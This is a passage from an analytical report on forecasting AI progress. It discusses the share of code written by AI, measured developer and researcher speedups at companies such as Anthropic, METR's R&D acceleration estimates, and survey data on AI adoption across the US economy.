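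Amodei judged his prediction more favorably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects these statements and tests the prediction on its most favourable reading, which covers only Anthropic. It concludes that the prediction was still probably false in October 2025. AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but the company-wide average was nearer 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if every useful throwaway script is counted, though few people would take "the code" to include those.

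Redwood Research also estimates how much credit Amodei should lose. His wording implied roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. The post's author had expected failure and guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit on a logarithmic score. This is a modest difference for a single prediction, and means the author would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did.

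The post expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and 15 months after Amodei spoke. After 14 months, the merged share was still only "more than 80%", although gaps in Anthropic's tracking could explain the shortfall. Amodei's forecast was therefore off by at least eight months on the strictest count at his own company, and by much more for the industry. Nobody can grade his statement about "essentially all" code, because he said only that it "may" happen, which is compatible with any outcome.

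A version that both sides could have accepted in March 2025 might have read:

> Will Claude have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase between 10 August and 10 September 2025? Lines count if they are of a kind that Anthropic's employees sometimes write, even if nobody would have written them without AI. Code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data and the output of ordinary code generators do not count. Only a figure that Anthropic publishes in a system card or similar formal document by 31 December 2025 settles the question. If Anthropic publishes no such figure, the question is void.

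Most of these exclusions follow Redwood Research's grading rules. The post's author trusts the precise statements in system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, more than Amodei's remarks in interviews. Amodei would also have had to state a probability. In October, Redwood Research was still urging Anthropic to publish such a figure, so the question could easily have ended up void. A forecaster writing a question about a company's internal data should therefore first try to get the company to promise to publish them. A prediction about the whole industry would need a separate question and a named survey to settle it.

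### The ceiling at 100%

Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code a day. If the reported share written by AI rises from 90% to 99%, the number of lines written by people falls from 100 to 10, a 90% drop. A rise from 50% to 59% is also nine points, but it reduces human-written lines from 500 to 410, a drop of only 18%.

Google's figures show how this can mislead a forecaster. Its share went from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026. At each step, the number of AI-written lines per human-written line tripled, and the second tripling took only about six months. The last three rows of this table assume, purely for illustration, that it keeps tripling every six months:

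| Date | AI lines per human line | AI's share | Rise since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 0.33 | 25% | |
| Autumn 2025 | 1 | 50% | 25 points |
| April 2026 | 3 | 75% | 25 points |
| October 2026 | 9 | 90% | 15 points |
| April 2027 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| October 2027 | 81 | 98.8% | 2.4 points |

In a plot of the share alone, progress would appear to slow to a stop in 2027, even though the ratio had been growing at the same pace throughout. Measurement would also become harder, because Anthropic's two ways of counting differ by up to ten points, which is more than the rise from 90% to 99%.

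For some engineers, the share of code written by AI has already reached 100%, so it cannot rise further as models improve. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

Reporting the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines, or just the number of human-written lines, would avoid the 100% ceiling, but human-written lines would still be hard to measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For every 100 lines merged in 2024, that is 800 lines, of which up to 160 are not attributed to Claude. If Claude wrote none of those 160, the code it didn't write may have increased by up to 60%. More likely, much of the remainder is automatically generated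 code or Claude's own untracked work, in which case the count of unattributed lines is a poor measure of how much code people still write.

Output per person can also keep rising after the share has nearly stopped growing. Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its pre-AI level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It reached 5.8 times the pre-AI level in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Output per person therefore more than tripled over those two quarters, while the share could not have doubled because it started above 50%.

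By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage of code written by AI relevant. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead.

### Why a high share can mean a small speedup

AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor of 1.22 to 2.57 (95% confidence interval). If AI does half of a task and uses twice as many lines as a person would, its share of the code is 67%.

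People also have AI write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a web page for watching long agent runs. He suggests that such code might be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. If an engineer still writes 100 useful lines by hand and has AI add 900 lines of this kind, AI's share is 90%. But if each added line is worth 5% as much as a normal one, the total value rises by only 45%, and the engineer's original work is no faster than before.

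The biggest reason a large share of AI-written code doesn't produce an equally large speedup is that engineers also do other work. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on design, meetings and reviewing colleagues' changes. If AI does 90% of the writing and using it takes no extra time, the same work takes 22 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. At 99%, it takes 20.2 hours, a speedup of 2.0x. If AI did those shares of all the engineer's work, the speedup would rise from 10x to 100x.

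Review may take longer because there is more code to read, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It also concedes that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tries to infer researcher uplift from that rise, but he needs further assumptions about how researchers spend their time.

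Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that having AI write 90% of the code at Anthropic would speed up its engineers by less than 2x. A reader of its post objected that good engineers take responsibility for the code they merge, so the extra code could not be that poor, and would have been surprised by a speedup below 4x. Learning that Anthropic had reached 90% would not have settled their disagreement, because both estimates assumed that share.

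### Better measures of automated coding

**The share of code merged without human review** is closer to what the Automated Coder milestone requires, since a company that could do without its engineers could also do without their reviews. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Missing the rest is a good reason to keep people involved, so a rise in unreviewed merges would be informative.

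A rise in the share of merges that go unreviewed could also be a sign of carelessness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how often AI makes high-stakes decisions alongside the number of defects found in its work, and unreviewed merges should be tracked alongside defects in the same way. If unreviewed merges rise while defects stay level, the company has probably found that it can trust the AI. This share has a ceiling too, but companies still seem to be far below it.

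One advantage of measuring **researchers' time spent coding** is that a flood of low-value code cannot inflate the figure unless people spend hours on it. The measure could also help explain a rise in output. Kwa calculates that researchers who once spent half their time coding could produce eight times as much code while now spending either 17% or 83% of their time on it. Each hour would have to yield about 23 times as much code as before at 17%, but only about five times as much at 83%. Time spent coding can therefore go up or down as AI improves, so a forecaster needs output figures to interpret it. Whoever runs the survey must also specify whether directing an AI agent counts as coding. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the time with tracking software, which takes more effort than a headcount.

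**Hiring** is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check, because they can estimate headcount from public sources, and it reflects how a company spends its own money. But a low-cost engineer is worth hiring if there is enough useful work to do, and Amodei argued in 2025 that AI would make programmers more productive as long as parts of the job still needed them. Hiring could therefore stay strong even with a 90% share, and might not fall until AI can do those parts too. Junior jobs could go earlier. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* cites a Stanford study that found entry-level software employment down nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. A hiring question should count junior and experienced engineers separately and compare AI companies with other software firms, since a weak economy would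 reduce hiring at both.

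## Measured speedups to AI research

A company can have AI write 90% of its code while its engineers work less than twice as fast. To find out how much AI speeds up AI research, somebody has to measure speed itself. Published figures range from a slowdown to 12x, partly because they describe different things:

- **Coding uplift** covers only how fast software engineers work.
- **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, which also depends on choosing experiments and making sense of the results.
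- **R&D speedup** is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour.

A company can have a coding uplift of 20x and an R&D speedup of only 1.4x. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes coding 20 times as fast, researcher uplift is 1.9x, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Research speeds up even less, because experiments also need computing power, which AI has not increased. If labour counts for slightly more than half of research progress, as a formula discussed below assumes, research goes about 1.4 times as fast.

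### Randomised trials

Researchers can measure coding uplift by letting developers use AI on a random half of their tasks and comparing completion times. METR first did this between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistaken belief still matters because most later evidence comes from people judging their own speed.

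In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
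| Ten from the original group, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

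In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each, for a total of 80 hours. With AI, the eight shorter tasks take 36 hours instead of 40, and the two long ones take two hours each. This halves the total to 40 hours, a 2x speedup. But if the developer submits only the shorter tasks to a trial, it will measure a time saving of 10%.

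METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR is considering other designs, each with its own drawbacks. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would prevent them from withholding any, but the tasks might be less like their normal work. Having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing might lead even more of them to refuse to join. Short, well-paid experiments might get better cooperation. People will probably become still less willing to work without AI as it improves, so basing a 2027 indicator on a trial of this kind would be risky.

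### What people report about themselves

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and a company can run them on its own staff. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. Respondents answered separate questions about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work had become to their team. For example, a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard may save a week, but the dashboard might hardly matter to the project.

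The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians of 1.4x to 2x. On one of these questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. These answers imply that the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months in the first year, but that the next doubling would take about 20 months.

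Anthropic's figure of 4x comes from a Slack poll of 130 staff in March 2026. Kwa calls it a median rather than a geometric mean. Anthropic's staff may well gain more from AI than METR's respondents, since they can use unreleased models. But METR suspects that the staff were thinking of their speed on current tasks, including tasks they would never have started without AI. METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them.

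METR also has doubts about its survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

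Those developers believed they were 1.2 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for the same error today would reduce METR's 2x to 1.4x and Anthropic's 4x to 2.8x. But there is no good reason to expect exactly the same error, because inexperience with AI explained part of it in 2025 and Anthropic's staff are experienced. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of everyone's work, since they may judge it more soberly than the people doing it.

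### Estimating researcher uplift from code output

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the calculation is simple enough to check:

1. Measure the growth in code output per person. At Anthropic it was eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
2. Estimate how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
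3. Assume that AI does nothing for the rest of their work, so its output stays at 1x.
4. Raise each output to the power of its share of time and multiply the results.

Researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The researcher in the earlier example gained only 1.9x from much faster coding because the mix of work stayed the same. In Kwa's formula, researchers can produce more code relative to everything else, and the extra code has some value.

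The result depends heavily on step 2. The uplift would be 2x if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and 4x if they had spent two thirds. Better records of how people used their time before AI would improve the estimate more than refining the formula would.

The formula also assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is little use without the other. When it is high, they are like butter and margarine. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1. For other values, with β as the share of time once spent coding, g as the coding uplift per hour, M as the growth in code output and U as researcher uplift:

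U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Nobody has measured g directly, but with M = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ leaves only one possible g and therefore one possible U:

| σ | Coding uplift per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
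| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly the whole week coding, so they would need only a modest speedup per hour to write eight times as much.

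The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. It works best when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold growth Kwa used. Raising σ from 1 to 1.5 changes Kwa's estimate only from 2.83x to 2.86x. If code output were 20 times its old level, the same change would raise the estimate from 4.5x to 5.2x. Anyone who repeats the calculation in 2027 will therefore need a more precise estimate of σ than Kwa did.

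Wordy code is a bigger problem. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines with AI. If the ratio is the same at Anthropic, useful output rose only 4.4-fold, and researcher uplift is 4.4^0.5, or 2.1x. A verbosity factor above two would put the uplift below 2x. Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, which gives 2.33x to 2.66x without a correction for verbosity and 1.84x to 2.08x with one.

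Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth, because output per person more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code. He is less sure how much of the growth is code that nobody needed, or that people wrote because they enjoy working with AI. But assuming that AI helps only with coding makes the estimate too low. If AI made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

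### From researcher uplift to overall progress

To allow for compute, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

AI multiplies labour by 2.83 and leaves compute unchanged, so the speedup is 2.83^0.55 × 1^0.45, or 1.77x. A 2x speedup would need a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress and was helping with engineering more than with research judgment. That report is compatible with a researcher uplift well above 2x.

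This conversion may still be too generous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates the compute that researchers use for experiments from the compute that trains the final model. More training compute improves models even without new ideas, and faster researchers do not make it grow faster. At the growth rates in METR's simple timelines model (2.6-fold a year for compute and fivefold for software), software supplies about 63% of progress on a logarithmic scale:

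Overall speedup = 0.37 + 0.63 × software speedup

If Greenblatt's formula describes only software progress, Kwa's 1.77x becomes an overall speedup of about 1.5x. Other values of researcher uplift convert as follows:

| Researcher uplift | Where it comes from | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84x | Kwa's lowest estimate after correcting for verbosity | 1.4x | 1.25x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7x | 1.4x |
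| 2.83x | Kwa's simple formula | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll, at face value | 2.1x | 1.7x |

The speedup caused by AI is also different from the total speedup. Kwa imagines compute growing eightfold over the next two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast, but AI would contribute only a factor of 2. Forecasters need the total to estimate when AGI will arrive and AI's contribution to tell whether AI is improving itself.

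### Why a time horizon is not a speedup

METR's best-known results measure what models can do, not how much faster people work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

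METR needed the harder tasks because models could already complete nearly all the old ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as almost saturated early in the year.

Models do worse on work that requires judgment, although they are improving there too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is much closer to research than fixing a bug is, so these results suggest that AI may speed up coding long before it speeds up the rest of a researcher's work.

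The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well, but this has not been tested.

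In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a trend through the early data may mistake the ease of the first increase for faster progress.

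Even a perfectly measured horizon does not determine a speedup. Suppose a task takes a researcher 24 hours by hand, and a model with a 24-hour horizon succeeds half the time. The researcher spends three hours explaining the task and checking the result, and does the work by hand if the model fails. The average time is 3 + 0.5 × 24, or 15 hours, a speedup of 1.6x. If explaining and checking took 12 hours, the average would be 24 hours and AI would save no time. With three hours of overhead and an 80% success rate, the speedup would be 3.1x.

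Such tasks are also only part of a researcher's job. If they took up 30% of the researcher's time, a 1.6x speedup on them would make the researcher about 1.1 times as productive overall. Ordinary work may be messier than METR's tasks. Naam found that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

### One lab's speedup

A more direct way to estimate R&D speedup is to compare a company's rate of progress before and after it began using AI heavily. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic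 supplied free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

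*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues based their estimate of a 1.7x speedup from AI on these figures. METR's 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives 1.7x. By the formulas above, an overall speedup of 1.7x requires a researcher uplift of about 4x, so it is a much stronger claim than a 1.7x increase in researcher productivity.

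Cotra thinks the necessary uplift is larger still. She calculates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve roughly two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. She guesses that the uplift needed today is around 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, although they are again judging their own speed.

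The speedup at Anthropic is a very informative indicator because forecasters had expected such different values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI.) Davidson takes the result as evidence against economists who thought a shortage of compute would stop extra labour from having much effect, though he still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

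The number is uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4x. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. Because the jump may not recur, this fit implies less progress over the next year than a steady 1.9x.

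Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Anyone who accepts the 80% figure is therefore relying on METR's judgment.

The estimates for spring and autumn do not fit together well, either. In one run of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.6x, well below Kwa's 2.5x for the same quarter. If Kwa is right, the speedup was already about 1.4x in the spring and has grown more slowly since, which would be a reason to expect later dates.

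Anthropic's safety policy shows how awkward such estimates can be for a forecasting question. It sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the same company document. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

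Rounding could therefore have decided the answer to a question with a threshold of 2x. A threshold of about 3x would be safer for 2027 because it is above the whole confidence interval for 2026. The question should also specify the index, the baseline period, whether unreleased models count and whether the trend may include a jump. News coverage often drops such details. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but leaves out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

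### Which figures companies could report

Companies already hold data that would make these estimates less dependent on guesswork. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. These six seem the most useful for judging a speedup:

| Metric | What it could show | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether more research still requires more people | Companies; outsiders could estimate it from public sources |
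| Distribution of compute | How much goes to experiments, training and customers | Companies; outsiders could estimate it; governments could collect it confidentially |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to chips | Companies; governments could collect it confidentially |
| Researchers' use of time | Which parts of the job people still do | Companies, using tracking software that outside groups could build |
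| Staff surveys | How much more productive people feel, by team | Companies, using questions that outside groups could design |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Whether companies trust AI with more than routine work | Companies; governments could collect it confidentially |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively easy for companies to track. Records of researchers' time would help show how easily code substitutes for other work, which Kwa had to treat as unknown. Chan and colleagues also propose trials comparing people with AI, which would take much more effort.

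None of these metrics is enough by itself. The capital share can rise because chips have become more expensive, and headcount can fall because a company is short of money. The metrics are more informative together, and the distribution of compute is especially useful for separating AI's contribution from other causes. For example, a company's research might speed up while its headcount stays the same. If its compute for experiments has doubled, then by Greenblatt's formula the extra compute accounts for a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37x. If that compute has not grown either, AI becomes a much more likely explanation.

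Companies may refuse to publish such figures, since competitors could see from them how each company divides its resources. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide a large speedup at one of them. An outside evaluator with access to each company's figures could still report such a speedup, as METR did for Anthropic.

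## AI adoption and productivity across the economy

The evidence on research speedups comes from a handful of AI companies. People who expect AI to spread slowly make predictions about the rest of the economy, where the data come mostly from surveys and government statistics. Surveys from 2026 found rates of AI use ranging from 16% to nearly 90%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

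### Why adoption figures differ

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size and counts each one equally. It most recently found that 25.0% use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The polling company Gallup, which surveys employees, reports that in August 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Counting occasional users as well as daily ones therefore more than triples Gallup's figure.

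Measuring AI adoption by counting businesses gives a different answer from counting workers, because most businesses are tiny while most people work for large ones. Suppose a town has 99 businesses with ten employees each and one with 1,000. If the large business and nine of the small ones use AI, they make up 10% of businesses but employ 55% of the town's workers. If half of those employees use AI themselves, 27% of the town's workers use it.

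*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares figures on AI adoption at the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI according to Census results, and 41% of workers used generative AI on the job. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used some form of AI. Weighting by employment explains only part of this range. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting the Census results this way raised the share from 18% to 32%. Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, while executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

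Measured adoption also depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that this raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17%. Several early papers treated the low rates under the old wording as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

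Even the new question may miss some AI use. The main European survey asks firms about each of eight AI technologies. Based on how European firms answer narrow and broad questions, the St. Louis Fed economists would have expected about 34% of American firms to report some use in early 2025.

The consultancy McKinsey reports much higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. However, only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

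This 37% is a share of respondents, though people often describe it as a share of companies. It depends on the respondents' judgment because company accounts don't list AI's contribution separately. Profit is also a poor measure of AI's economic effect. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

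Two other surveys cover American workers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 adults.

| Source | Who counts | What they report | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses | AI use in any business function in the last two weeks | Late 2026 | 25% |
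| Gallup | US employees | Daily use at work | August 2026 | 16% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers, including the self-employed | Use for work at least monthly | Summer 2026 | 45% |
| Nordqvist | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Use of generative AI for work | May 2026 | 45% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations worldwide | Their organisation's regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
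| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations worldwide | Any contribution to operating profit | May–June 2026 | 37% |

The GenAI Adoption Tracker estimates that in May workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Lazer and colleagues found that more than half of the time saved comes from the 9% of workers who save at least eight hours a week. A forecaster interested in AI's economic effects should track hours as well as the number of users, because the number of users doesn't measure how much work AI does.

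### The lag between a technology and its effects

Electricity is a well-documented example of slow adoption. Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factory design was a major reason for the delay. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from long rotating shafts, and many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the work. This often required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about four decades after Edison's station opened.

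Many organisations may now be at a similar early stage with AI. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that have introduced AI think it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there.

AI is nevertheless spreading faster than factory electrification did. If adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the odds that a business has adopted the technology grow by a constant factor each year. Electric motors went from 5% to 50% in 20 years, so their odds grew by about 16% a year. The Census figure for AI rose from about 18% to 25% in roughly a year, so its odds grew by about 52%. From 25%, AI adoption would reach 31% in two more years at electricity's pace, or 43% at its own recent pace. The comparison is rough, because using a chatbot once in two weeks is a much lower threshold for adoption than running a factory on electricity.

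A two-year indicator can therefore measure whether businesses are starting to use AI, but the two years may end before businesses reorganise around it. If AI followed electricity's timetable, a forecaster would see adoption rise by six percentage points by the deadline and no surge in productivity, however capable the technology was. The lag could be much shorter for AI, because it runs on computers that firms already own and may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. But even the lag Amodei estimates, a year or two or at most five, could extend past the deadline.

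### Two adoption predictions

This question would resolve:

> Will the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey show that at least 37% of US businesses used AI in any of their business functions, averaged over the survey periods ending in October and November 2028? The question uses the national estimate that counts each business equally, as published on 31 December 2028. It is void if the Bureau changes the wording of its survey question or stops asking it.

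The threshold is about halfway between the two projections, 31% and 43%. Businesses' own plans provide another check. Lichtenberg reports that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI within six months, but that figure almost certainly includes current users, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts expected use only a few points above current use. If the odds kept growing at the pace those plans imply, adoption would reach about 39% in two years. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* finds that businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted, then faster, and more recently at about the predicted rate.

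The next prediction looks just as precise:

> By 31 December 2028, 60% of US companies will have integrated AI into their core operations.

The forecast has a number, a country and a date, but nobody could settle whether it came true, because it doesn't specify a data source or whether a company with 10,000 employees counts the same as a corner shop, and it leaves "integrated" and "core operations" undefined. Even professional pollsters can confuse the share of employees with the share of organisations. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but its page later restates this as 49% of US organisations. In 2028, one side could cite a survey of executives and the other the Census figure, and both could claim the forecast had been settled in their favour.

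### What official statistics show

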